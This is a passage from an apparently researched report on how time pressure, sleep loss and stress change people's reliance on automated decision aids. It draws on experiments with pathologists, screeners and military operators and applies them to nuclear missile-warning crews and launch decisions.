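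Most of these participants were novices or students, who might lean on an aid because they lack skill. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a prediction from a real AI system. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

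| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI's prediction | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. With the countdown, the weight on the pathologist's estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A separate measure of reliance, which runs from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

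Greater reliance under pressure isn't necessarily a bias, and here the increase in the AI's weight may have been about right. The countdown made the pathologists' unaided errors about 13 per cent larger, and so their variance about 27 per cent larger. By the rule given earlier, the ratio of the AI's weight to the pathologist's should also rise by 27 per cent, from 0.72 to about 0.92. It rose to 0.96. This rough calculation assumes that the pathologists weighted the AI correctly without the countdown and that their errors were independent of the AI's.

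The researchers measured automation bias using a cut-off of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for some genetic tests. An estimate on the wrong side of it could lead to the wrong treatment. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 per cent, a pathologist who had been right alone moved to the wrong side with wrong AI advice. There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it. The AI corrected errors in only 29 cases, though the difference could be chance. It still made the average estimate more accurate. Warning crews also have to turn graded evidence into a category (no, medium or high confidence), so an aid could improve their average judgement without reducing the number of wrong reports.

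The pathologists mostly resisted advice that would have moved their answer across the threshold, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers concluded that automation bias was probably not the main bias. But when wrong advice did overturn a right answer, the harm seemed larger under time pressure, with an average error of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the experiment, adds that reliance in these cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65 under time pressure.

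The finding about harm is weak because it compares two sets of only 19 cases, in which the errors varied widely. If we treat the cases as independent, the difference of about eight points has a standard error of about six, so chance could easily have produced it. The 7 per cent figure lacks a control group that repeated the task without the AI, and some pathologists would probably have crossed the 25 per cent line on a second look anyway. The evidence that the countdown increased reliance overall is stronger, although the noisier first estimates under pressure could account for some of the change in the weights.

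### Military tasks

Boussemart and colleagues studied a task closer to military command. Sixteen people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles to missions on a simulated planning display. They could do this by hand or ask the software for a plan, which always met the fixed requirements but usually wasn't the best available. They had five minutes in the easier scenario. In the harder one, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

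Participants' odds of making more use of the software were twice as high in the harder scenario, and the quality of the plans did not differ significantly. Several participants said afterwards that they should have asked for the software's help when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Some had refused to use an algorithm that the researchers described as less than optimal. The best result in the harder scenario came from a participant who accepted the software's plan as good enough and then improved one part of it.

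Time pressure can therefore also make people overlook a useful aid, at least one they have to call up themselves. But the harder scenario combined a short deadline with a change of orders, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also couldn't reveal much overreliance, because the software never produced a plan that broke the fixed requirements.

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Acting as drone operators, the participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some cases they also received AI advice after reviewing the scenario. They attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones. The researchers reported no effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates.

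Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they used the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with the longer deadline and 71 with the shorter one. Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under pressure as support for the idea that deadlines may lead to overreliance. However, someone can feel less responsible and still make the same decision. The paper gives the rate of attacks but not how often participants agreed with the AI, and reliance could increase while that rate stayed stable if the advice led to extra attacks in some cases and fewer in others. Salatino and colleagues also cite *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, in which Tatasciore and Loft's participants detected fewer of an aid's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

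### If the aid does better alone, why not just follow it?

In Rieger and Manzey's experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In their later search study, this was true with and without time pressure. An operator who overrules a good aid will sometimes correct an error, but may more often replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a deadline also worsens the operator's own judgement, there seems to be a case for telling operators to follow the aid. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might be a way to stop people from underusing highly reliable automation.

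Following an aid blindly does not always give the most accurate answers. In the first air traffic experiment by Strickland and colleagues, participants using a 90 per cent accurate aid did slightly better than the aid alone. In the 2021 luggage experiment, the result depended on the deadline. With ten seconds, participants were better than the aid at telling images with weapons from images without them (a sensitivity of 2.81 against 2.59), but with five seconds they were worse (1.96). Following the aid blindly would therefore have been more accurate at five seconds, but not at ten.

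Applying this reasoning requires knowing how reliable the aid is. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the aid's error rate or can measure it against known answers. For a missile-warning aid, the rate of missed attacks remains partly a guess. To be 95 per cent confident that an aid missed fewer than one attack in 100, its developers would need to see it detect about 300 attacks without a miss. An aid that did well on test launches might still do badly against an enemy trying to deceive it, or when part of the sensor network had failed.

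The laboratory results also come from tasks in which targets are common. The aid in the 2021 luggage experiment caught 29 of every 30 weapons and wrongly flagged 8 of every 30 harmless images. Because half of the images contained a weapon, 78 per cent of its alarms were right. If only one image in 100,000 had contained a weapon, about one in 28,000 of the same aid's alarms would have been right. Even if the aid outscores the pair when half of the cases are real, that does not show whether people should act on its alarms when almost no cases are real.

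Whether an operator should follow the aid also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the earlier illustrative calculation, an operator who followed the aid instead of making a good check would catch about five more attacks and pass on 9,500 more false alarms. Following the aid would be better only if missing an attack were at least 1,900 times as bad as passing on a false alarm.

A deadline changes this figure. The table compares the good check with a hurried one that confirms 80 per cent of real attacks and 20 per cent of false alarms. It also shows a severe crisis, in which one suspicious event in 1,000 is an attack instead of one in 100,000. All numbers are for ten million events.

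| Situation | Attacks lost by checking | False alarms removed by checking | How many times worse a missed attack must be for following the aid to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times, good check | 5 | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Ordinary times, hurried check | 20 | 8,000 | 400 |
| Severe crisis, good check | 495 | 9,490 | 19 |
| Severe crisis, hurried check | 1,980 | 7,990 | 4 |

Time pressure strengthens the case for following the aid, because a rushed check is less reliable. But in this example, the assumed chance of an attack matters much more than the quality of the check. There is no long record of similar crises from which to measure that chance, and officials who overestimated it would conclude that they should follow the aid even though nearly all its alarms were still false.

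There is also no agreed value for the last column. In the luggage experiment, a wrong answer affected only one of a participant's 240 trials, so it made sense to judge a strategy by its average result. A nuclear decision might happen only once. An official could reasonably think that starting a nuclear war by mistake is worse than losing the silo missiles and still having submarines. On that view, following the aid would not be the better choice in any row of the table.

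The argument is more plausible for the warning crew, the first step in the chain. A crew that reports medium confidence triggers a conference rather than a launch, and other people may still catch the mistake, so passing on a false alarm may be tolerable. But if the crew simply passed on whatever the aid flagged, the people who received the report might believe that a trained crew had already checked it.

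### From seconds to minutes

Apart from the missile-planning study, the experiments with stated deadlines gave people between 4 and 25 seconds. A warning crew has about three minutes from first detection, and the president may have seven. Time pressure depends on how much time people have compared with what the task needs, so these longer deadlines don't necessarily mean less pressure. Ten seconds, for example, was the relaxed condition in the 2021 luggage experiment and the rushed one in the pathology experiment. To compare a warning crew's time pressure with that in the experiments, researchers would have to measure how long its members take to examine the data without a deadline, and how much worse they do when they must report in three minutes.

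Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure on pathologists at work usually comes from a large number of cases, not a countdown on each one. Missile-warning crews can face both during a regional war, when any of many launches might need a report within minutes. The experiments that varied the time per image do not show how a crew would divide its attention between several launches at once.

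In the laboratory, extra time gave some participants ten seconds instead of five to look at the same X-ray, but a commander who could wait for the radars would gain a second source of evidence besides the infrared picture. These experiments did not test whether people under pressure would wait for a second source, or whether a confident recommendation from an aid would persuade them that they didn't need one.

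## What fatigue and sleep loss do to reliance

A missile warning can reach people who have been awake all night or were asleep a few minutes earlier. In the experiment that most directly tested how sleep loss affects reliance on a decision aid, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than they did when rested. This is surprising, because tired operators might be expected to save effort by accepting whatever the aid recommends. Whether a nuclear crew would also check more thoroughly when tired depends on what sort of fatigue its members have and what else they have to do.

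Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022), in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, distinguish sleep deprivation, in which a person goes at least one night without any sleep, from sleep restriction, in which a person sleeps too little for several nights in a row. Laboratories mostly study deprivation because it produces large effects quickly, but restriction is more common in everyday life, and several days of it can impair thinking about as much as one or two days without sleep. People who are short of sleep for many nights also judge their own condition poorly. In one experiment that the review describes, people who had only four or six hours for sleep each night felt sleepier at first, but their sleepiness ratings then hardly rose while their performance kept getting worse.

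Fatigue can also come from the time of day, long hours at the same task, or sleep inertia, which is impaired thinking in the minutes after waking. People at different points in the nuclear decision chain are likely to have different kinds of fatigue.

| Condition | Who is most likely to have it |
|---|---|
| Sleep deprivation | Crews and commanders who stay up through a crisis |
| Sleep restriction | Missile crews and others on irregular schedules |
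| The body clock's nightly low | Warning crews on night shift |
| Long hours on task | Missile crews on alerts of a day or more |
| Sleep inertia | A president or adviser whom an alarm wakes at night |

Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea* describes the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a naval collision in the Singapore Strait at 5:24 a.m. The collision happened during the body clock's low, which the board places at roughly 2 to 6 a.m. The board found that acute fatigue had affected how well the sailors on the bridge understood their situation and responded to what they believed was a steering emergency. The ship's changing watch schedule had made the fatigue worse by shifting their hours of sleep from day to day.

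### The schedules of missile and warning crews

The best public information is about the officers who staff the underground launch centres of the US silo-based missile force. The *Silver Lining Study* (2024), which covers Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, reports that these officers traditionally worked a three-day cycle of at least 24 hours on alert, 24 hours on travel and administration, and 24 hours off. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a 2006 Air Force trial of longer alerts, in which three-person crews stayed for 72 hours with two officers in the underground capsule at a time. The magazine's *72-Hour Alerts Coming Soon* reported that the general in charge approved the change after three months.

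In a 2020 health assessment, 76 per cent of the missile officers who responded had difficulty being rested for duty, and 29 per cent never felt adequately rested. Later that year the Air Force lengthened alerts to protect crews from Covid-19, and the longer alerts made crews more tired. Over nine months, the Malmstrom unit tried different crew sizes and shift lengths, and settled on a three-week cycle of seven days on alert, seven days of recovery, and seven days of training and administration. The unit judged seven days to be the longest safe alert because crews began to show fatigue from the task itself between the eighth and tenth days. The number of alerts officers missed each month fell by 86 per cent.

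That can't be credited to the new cycle alone, because the unit also changed the crews' surroundings and taught them about sleep, nutrition and fitness. But the *Silver Lining Study* reports that all the Air Force's missile operations groups adjusted their schedules in line with its findings. The weekly cycle can still include long shifts, since the Malmstrom crews tried 24 hours on and 24 off as well as 16- and 12-hour shifts. In February 2025, The Christian Science Monitor's *Deep underground, missileers watch over America’s nuclear weapons* described two lieutenants starting a 24-hour shift in a launch capsule.

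Surveys of these officers suggest that fatigue is a long-standing problem, but they do not measure it well. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013) reported on an unpublished RAND study, commissioned by the Air Force, in which 13 launch officers and 20 junior security airmen averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale, where four or more meant burnout. Fox News' *A summary of highlights from RAND survey* lists unpredictable schedules among the causes of stress participants named. For *Perceptions of the Effects of Launch Control Center Environmental Exposures*, Ramie (2026) collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 17 missile officers. Her themes include disrupted sleep and a "culture of silence", which suggests that commanders may not always hear when a crew is too tired.

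Missile crews do not judge the warning behind an order, so their fatigue matters more for how they carry out an order than for whether a false alarm leads to one. Warning crews do make that judgement, but less is public about their hours. Some Space Force operators rotate between 8- and 12-hour shifts. *Military Readiness* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, surveyed service members about their sleep, including missile officers and watch-floor officers. Many respondents slept too little and about half slept badly, but GAO does not generalise from these results because only 245 of the 1,720 people sampled gave usable answers. Larger military surveys have found for more than a decade that most service members sleep six hours or less a night, although the Department of Defense recommends at least seven.

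A typical crew member is therefore more likely to be short of sleep over many nights than to have gone one full night without it. But almost all experiments on fatigue and decision aids have tested people after one night without sleep.

### A night awake with a decision aid

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) tested 32 engineering students aged 19 to 32. The students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When an alarm signalled a failure, they had to find the cause and order the right repair. As secondary tasks, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

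Half of the students had an aid that diagnosed the fault and left the rest to them. The other half had a more automated aid that also carried out all the necessary steps once the student agreed. Both groups could check a diagnosis against the system's own readings, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it. The students had trained for four hours and passed a test. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check it.

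Each student did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. They got up at 8 a.m. on both days, so they had been awake for at least 20 hours when the night session began. Half did the day session first. In each session they worked without the aid for 40 minutes, with it for two hours, and then without it for another 40 minutes. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the aided part of the second session, after 36 correct ones over the two sessions.

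| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the relevant readings that students checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students took about 16 per cent longer to act on the aid's advice, and they were much less likely to accept its one error. The result was similar for both versions of the aid. The seven who accepted the error by day had looked at an average of 62 per cent of the readings they needed, while the nine who caught it had looked at all of them. Those seven also checked less and less as the session went on. In terms of the earlier calculation, sleep loss reduced *c*, the share of warnings that an operator accepts without a proper check.

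Reichenbach and colleagues had thought that sleep loss could either increase or reduce checking. In earlier studies of similar tasks, operators who had lost a night's sleep gathered less information about the system, so they might also have checked an aid less. The researchers explain the extra checking with the psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control, according to which people under strain protect the task they consider most important by working harder at it, and let less important tasks slip. The students may have known they were more likely to make mistakes and checked more to guard against them. They may also have clicked on more readings to stay awake, in which case the effect might disappear on a busier shift.

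The evidence for the extra checking is stronger than the evidence for the difference in errors. Every student did both a day and a night session, so the researchers could compare each student's checking by day and by night. But each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, and different students saw it by day and by night. If the time of the session made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven and one would still occur about 4 per cent of the time. The students who saw the wrong diagnosis at night had done their day session first, and the others had done their night session first, so the two groups differed in session order as well as in how tired they were.

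### What the extra checking cost

The students' care had drawbacks. They rated the night session as more effortful, and their responses to the icon, a secondary task, got slower as that session went on, even with the aid. During the day, they responded faster with the aid (1.9 seconds) than without it (2.0 seconds), presumably because it freed some of their attention. A warning crew also has secondary jobs, some of them important. A tired officer who concentrated on checking one alert might be slower to notice another launch or to answer a call from a command centre.

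The other problem appeared when students lost the aid. Researchers use *return to manual* for both the moment an operator takes over a task from automation and how well they then perform it. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs worked as fast at night as by day while they had it. After losing it, they took longer to identify faults at night than by day. Students whose aid had only given a diagnosis were slower at first at night, but they improved and showed no such slowdown after losing the aid.

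The aid that best protected tired people therefore also left them least ready to work without it. This finding is less certain than the one about checking, because the statistical evidence was borderline for how long students took to identify faults and weaker for how long oxygen stayed outside its limits. But a warning centre could plausibly have the same problem. If software that merged several sensors failed at 5 a.m., a crew used to the merged picture would have to read the separate feeds at the worst time of day.

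### Checking more without catching more

People on a night shift may have slept during the day, so researchers also need to know the effect of time of day alone. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues gave the same life-support simulation to 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. No one was kept up all night, though the people who came at 5 a.m. had probably cut their sleep short.

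The 5 a.m. group was also more active, inspecting the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, the 5 a.m. group took more steps to check it than they had taken for a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group did not. Clegg and colleagues write that this engagement helped the 5 a.m. group.

The accuracy figures do not support that. When the aid was right, 89 per cent of participants' repairs were correct on average. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 17 per cent, and the time of day made no difference. It rose to 66 per cent in the next test, when participants had no aid, although by then they had seen the aid fail. The 5 a.m. group looked at more of the evidence against the diagnosis but still mostly ordered the wrong repair.

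Training may explain why the students in Berlin did better. They had practised for four hours and passed a test, while these participants had spent 30 to 40 minutes on a slide presentation and five minutes practising. Someone who opens the right reading but cannot interpret it has reduced *c*, but *f*, the share of false alarms that a check fails to catch, remains very high. Extra checking at night would help a warning crew only if they could read the raw sensor data well enough to recognise the software's mistake.

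The participants also did a separate exercise with four tasks at once. They did most of it as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m., but they noticed only 64 per cent of the red warning lights, compared with 85 per cent in the afternoon. They missed more lights at 5 a.m. only when one of the other tasks was difficult. In earlier research, people rated watching for the lights as boring and unimportant. The finding fits Hockey's theory, since the participants neglected the task they didn't care about while keeping up the others.

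Time of day seems to matter more when people have also lost sleep. Clegg and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies in which sleep deprivation did three times as much harm during the body's night as during its day. That would make the last hours of a night without sleep considerably more dangerous than an early start.

### Navy operators awake for 24 hours

Most participants in these two experiments were students, but *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested serving US military personnel with formal training in the task, which was to search sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. The task resembles missile warning in some ways, because real threats are rare, operators may be tired, and they must state how confident they are in each report. Others then use that stated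 confidence to decide what to send to investigate.

The researchers analysed data from 36 people, who stayed awake for about 24 hours without caffeine or nicotine. Each did four sessions, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked alone in one of the first two sessions. In the other three, an aid circled each suspected target for them to accept or reject. The aid missed some targets and flagged some harmless objects. The researchers don't disclose its error rates but say they match those of systems in service.

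| With the aid | Rested | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted (overreliance) | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Right cues rejected (underreliance) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence in false alarms, from 1 to 5 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
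| Time to finish | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

The operators' ability to tell targets from other objects held steady, and they did not become more inclined to accept wrong cues. Fatigue may still have affected overreliance, however. Smith and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change. For wrong cues the factor was 1.01, so the data fitted both about equally well. For right cues, the data favoured no change by nearly ten to one.

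The operators did get worse at judging when they were right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their wrong ones. Smith and colleagues' measure is the chance that an operator was more confident in a random one of their correct detections than in a random one of their false alarms, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence did not distinguish the two at all, and 1 would mean that it separated them perfectly. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 because operators grew more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same.

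The change was modest, and the evidence for it was moderate. But missile-warning crews also have to report their confidence, and medium confidence is enough to start notifying the president. A tired crew could accept the software's alerts no more often than usual and still place too much confidence in a false alarm. A supervisor who monitored only how often the crew accepted alerts would miss this overconfidence.

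Trust also fell, but the operators did not reject more of the aid's cues. A tired crew's reported trust in its software would therefore be a poor measure of how much the crew relies on it.

The study did not test tired operators without the aid, so it cannot show whether the aid protected them from fatigue. Smith and colleagues doubt that it did, partly because operators in one of their earlier studies also maintained their performance through a similar night without an aid. The aid did not help rested operators, who found 79 per cent of the targets with or without it.

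The tired sessions also always came last, so the effects of fatigue are mixed with those of practice. The operators finished the last session 30 minutes faster than the rested one. Practice might have hidden some of the harm fatigue did, or the operators might have hurried to go home. Their trust in the aid could have fallen because they had seen more of its mistakes. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall to fatigue because the operators did not say they had become more familiar with the aid. But people can lose patience with a system's false alarms without feeling more familiar with it.

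### When the situation changes

In the Berlin experiment, students could catch the aid's mistake by following a procedure they already knew. A crew may also have to notice that a familiar procedure no longer works, for example because an enemy has begun to deceive the software. Kayser and colleagues report that sleep deprivation harms this kind of flexible thinking more than it harms logical tasks with fixed rules.

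*Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* (Ferguson) describes an experiment at Washington State University with 26 healthy adults, 13 of whom went without sleep for 62 hours. The participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. Responding to some numbers earned a pretend reward, and responding to others cost them money. After both groups began to learn which were which, the researchers reversed the rule without telling them. Rested participants worked out the change after 8 to 16 numbers, but the sleep-deprived ones had almost no success even after 40.

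Operators similarly learn about an aid from whether its recent answers turned out to be right. In the vessel-classification experiments by Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, even rested students were slow to adjust when an aid's reliability changed. If sleep loss slows this learning further, a tired operator might keep following an aid that had started to fail, or keep ignoring one that had given false alarms all week but had since been repaired.

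The effect in Washington State's experiment probably would not be the same size on a normal night shift. Its participants went 62 hours without sleep, about three times as long as the Berlin students had been awake when their night session began. They also had no decision aid and almost no time to think about each answer. But a commander could be awake for two or three days in a long crisis, when the meaning of a launch might change from one day to the next.

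### Woken at night

Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can affect even someone who has slept well. Smith and colleagues estimated alertness with a fatigue model that includes it as a separate process from time awake, accumulated sleep loss and the body clock. The grogginess is usually worst in the first few minutes and can take half an hour or more to clear.

A president might have to make a nuclear decision within that period. In Blair's reconstruction, if an aide woke the president at minute 5, the president would hear the options within five minutes of waking and have to decide within 15. Advisers may also have just woken up. In 1979, an officer reportedly woke President Carter's national security adviser because of a false alarm.

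None of these experiments tested people in their first minutes awake, so they cannot show whether someone just woken would follow or resist a recommendation. There are reasons to doubt that a president woken by a call would take the extra care that the Berlin students did. The students had felt sleepier and sleepier for hours, had used the aid for nearly two hours before it made its mistake, and could open the underlying readings. The president would have had no time to adjust and would hear only a summary and a recommendation over the phone. The urgency of the call might sharpen the president's thinking, but these experiments do not show how much or how quickly.

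### Do tired operators defer to the machine?

Sleep loss makes lapses of attention more common, and Kayser and colleagues report that it also makes people worse at detecting and correcting errors and at holding back a wrong response. An operator with those problems could easily miss the sign that an aid was wrong. Findings on risk-taking conflict. Reichenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which sleep-deprived people took fewer risks, while Kayser and colleagues cite work in which sleep-deprived people took more.

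But in the three experiments that measured how tired people used an aid, no group clearly deferred to it more. The Berlin students checked more and made fewer errors of this kind, the 5 a.m. group checked more without catching more errors, and the naval operators accepted wrong cues about as often as before. The effects of fatigue were instead slower responses, missed warning lights and misplaced confidence.

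Hockey's theory suggests this could change if operators thought another task mattered more than checking the aid. Tired people protect the task they think matters most, and the Berlin researchers had told their students to check the aid. A warning crew in a regional war might decide that its most important task was to report every launch on time, and fatigue might then make the crew neglect checking the software. Chronic sleep restriction could also weaken the effect, because people who don't realise how impaired they are have less reason to be careful.

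The Berlin students' extra care took extra time, which becomes another problem under a deadline. The students could see how long a fault had lasted, but nothing forced them to stop checking. Three more seconds on a single quick check would hardly matter to a crew with three minutes, but they would matter if several warnings arrived together. Suppose ten arrive at once, each check takes as long as it did in Berlin, and the crew accepts whatever it has no time to check.

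| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each check | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Checks completed in three minutes | 9 | 7 |
| Warnings accepted unchecked (*c*) | 10% | 30% |
| False alarms passed on, if 5% survive a check | 14.5% | 33.5% |

The tired crew is just as careful with each warning it examines, but it still passes on more than twice as many false alarms. Slower checking could also cause errors with a single warning that needed a long check. If a rested crew needed two minutes and 40 seconds, a crew that took 16 per cent longer would miss the three-minute deadline by about six seconds, so it would have to report before finishing the check or report late.

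A crew that ran out of time might dismiss the remaining warnings instead of accepting them, especially if its trust in the software had fallen overnight, as the naval operators' did. It would then pass on fewer false alarms but could miss a real attack. None of these experiments compared tired people with and without a short deadline, so they do not show whether a crew would accept or dismiss the warnings.

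## What stress, distraction and monotony do to reliance

A rested crew with enough time to check a warning may still check it badly because its members are frightened, have another task to do at the same time, or have watched an uneventful screen for hours. Each of these conditions changes what people pay attention to. There is good evidence that distraction makes people miss an automated system's failures. People under stress often consider fewer options, but the few experiments on whether stress makes people rely more or less on an AI adviser have conflicting results.

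### How stress narrows attention

*Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, a review for NASA (Staal, 2004), defines stress by how demanding a person thinks a situation is, how able they feel to cope, and how much they think coping matters. The same alert could therefore cause a new officer much more stress than an experienced one.

Most of the research Staal reviews suggests that people under stress take in a narrower range of information, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. In a 1954 experiment, people under threat of an electric shock remembered the main features of what they had read better than the details. Studies of divers suggested that danger focuses people on whatever they consider most important, and that experience weakens the effect by reducing anxiety. Noise had less consistent effects, narrowing attention in some studies but doing no harm or even helping in others.

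Tunnelling can make people rely more or less on a decision aid, depending on what they treat as important. An officer who focused only on a flashing alert and its confidence score might overlook a notice that a sensor was faulty, and so accept a false alarm. One who focused only on the infrared image might instead ignore good advice from the software.

Stress can also make people choose too early. Staal describes a 1987 experiment in which Keinan threatened students with electric shocks while they solved multiple-choice analogy problems. The stressed students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. None of the 101 students had a time limit, so a deadline can't explain these results. How they scanned the options was related to whether they answered correctly. Having some control over the source of stress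 made no difference.

A warning crew also has several options to consider, since a track could be an attack, a test launch, a space launch, solar glare or a sensor fault. If an aid has already named one of these, an officer who stops at the first plausible answer will probably accept the aid's answer. Stress would then raise *c*, the share of warnings accepted without a check, even with plenty of time left. This is only a prediction from Keinan's result, because the students in that study had no aid.

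Staal also cites an experiment by Driskell, Copper and Moran in which people who searched hurriedly and unsystematically did better than those who searched methodically, whose performance fell under time pressure. In another study, stress worsened the decisions of novice pilots but not of experts.

*Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?* describes a simulation in which police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot at armed and unarmed men. Officers whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more made fewer errors. The improvement was greatest for armed black men, whom stereotypes would make seem most threatening. Stress may therefore help people respond to a real threat, but a warning crew must also recognise when an apparent threat is false.

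Stress seems to impair harder reasoning more. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski gave 42 students problems with objectively correct answers, both under stress and in a calmer session. Higher cortisol led to worse decisions, and the students also felt short of time more often. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, a paper on firefighters, cites research suggesting that acute stress shifts people from deliberate choice to rules and habits. Firefighters are allowed to depart from standard procedure when lives are at risk and the situation is unprecedented, but stress may make them least likely to do so then. A missile-warning officer could have the same difficulty if following the usual procedure meant passing on a false alarm.

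### Stress and AI advice

In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) measured stress, trust and reliance together. They divided 36 people into three groups, who read about a mild, moderate or severe Covid-19 emergency and imagined themselves in it for three minutes. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, saw an AI adviser's recommendation, and could change their choice.

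The high-stress group trusted the AI less than the low-stress group did (3.7 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale), but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to its advice. When choosing supplies for a group of people, high-stress participants switched in 55 per cent of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI, compared with 30 per cent for low-stress participants. With only 12 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. But half of the high-stress group said in interviews that they gave the AI's advice more weight when choosing for others, because they thought it would know better than they did what most people needed. A commander who doubted their own judgement about millions of lives might also give an AI's advice more weight, even while saying they did not trust it.

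The choices had no correct answers, so the experiment could not distinguish overreliance from underreliance. Yang and colleagues also consider their method of inducing stress inadequate because it depended on imagination.

McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, used a stronger method, the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people typically give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges. Participants then learned patterns with advice from two AI partners, one much more reliable than the other. Stress affected reliance on the reliable partner, but paying participants for good performance affected it more. Neither had much effect on reliance on the unreliable partner. It is unclear from the abstract whether stress raised or lowered reliance. Participants took longer to reject advice than to follow it, and longest when they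 were both stressed and paid for good performance. Rejecting a reliable aid under stress may therefore take time that a warning crew doesn't have.

Money can also create pressure. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, see an AI's advice, and then confirm or change their answer. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants normally earned 50 cents for a correct answer. For some reviews they also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer, and for others they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

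People who had been right at first were less likely to resist wrong advice when they could lose money. The drop was about 6 per cent when the AI gave no explanation and 8 per cent when it gave a written one. With written explanations, people who had been wrong at first also became about 5 per cent less likely to accept good advice. The risk of losing money therefore made both overreliance and underreliance slightly worse in the group given written explanations. The 30-second limit had a stronger effect, even though people needed only about 30 seconds without it. With the limit, they rushed and finished in 20 seconds.

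These experiments show that stress can change trust without clearly changing reliance, and that pressure can make people worse at telling good advice from bad. They don't show that frightened people generally defer to machines. *Stress-Triggered Automation Reliance*, a student project, still lists greater compliance under stress as a hypothesis to test. The stressors in the experiments, such as losing 80 cents or giving an awkward speech, were also much milder than believing that missiles are on their way.

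### When other tasks compete

The multitask research on complacency discussed earlier began with a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) describe in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Participants who were not pilots used a simple flight simulator, in which they had to keep the aircraft on track, manage its fuel and watch the engine systems for faults. When they did all of this by hand, they detected more than 70 per cent of the faults.

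The researchers then automated the fault monitoring but left participants responsible for catching anything the automation missed. Participants' detection rate fell substantially when they were still tracking and managing fuel by hand, but not when supervising the automation was their only task.

A warning crew faces competing tasks during an alert, which is also when it most needs to check the software's conclusion carefully. A crew that supervised its software well on quiet nights might not do so then.

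Airline pilots have made this kind of error. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet whose crew was focused on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft slowly descended into the ground in clear weather.

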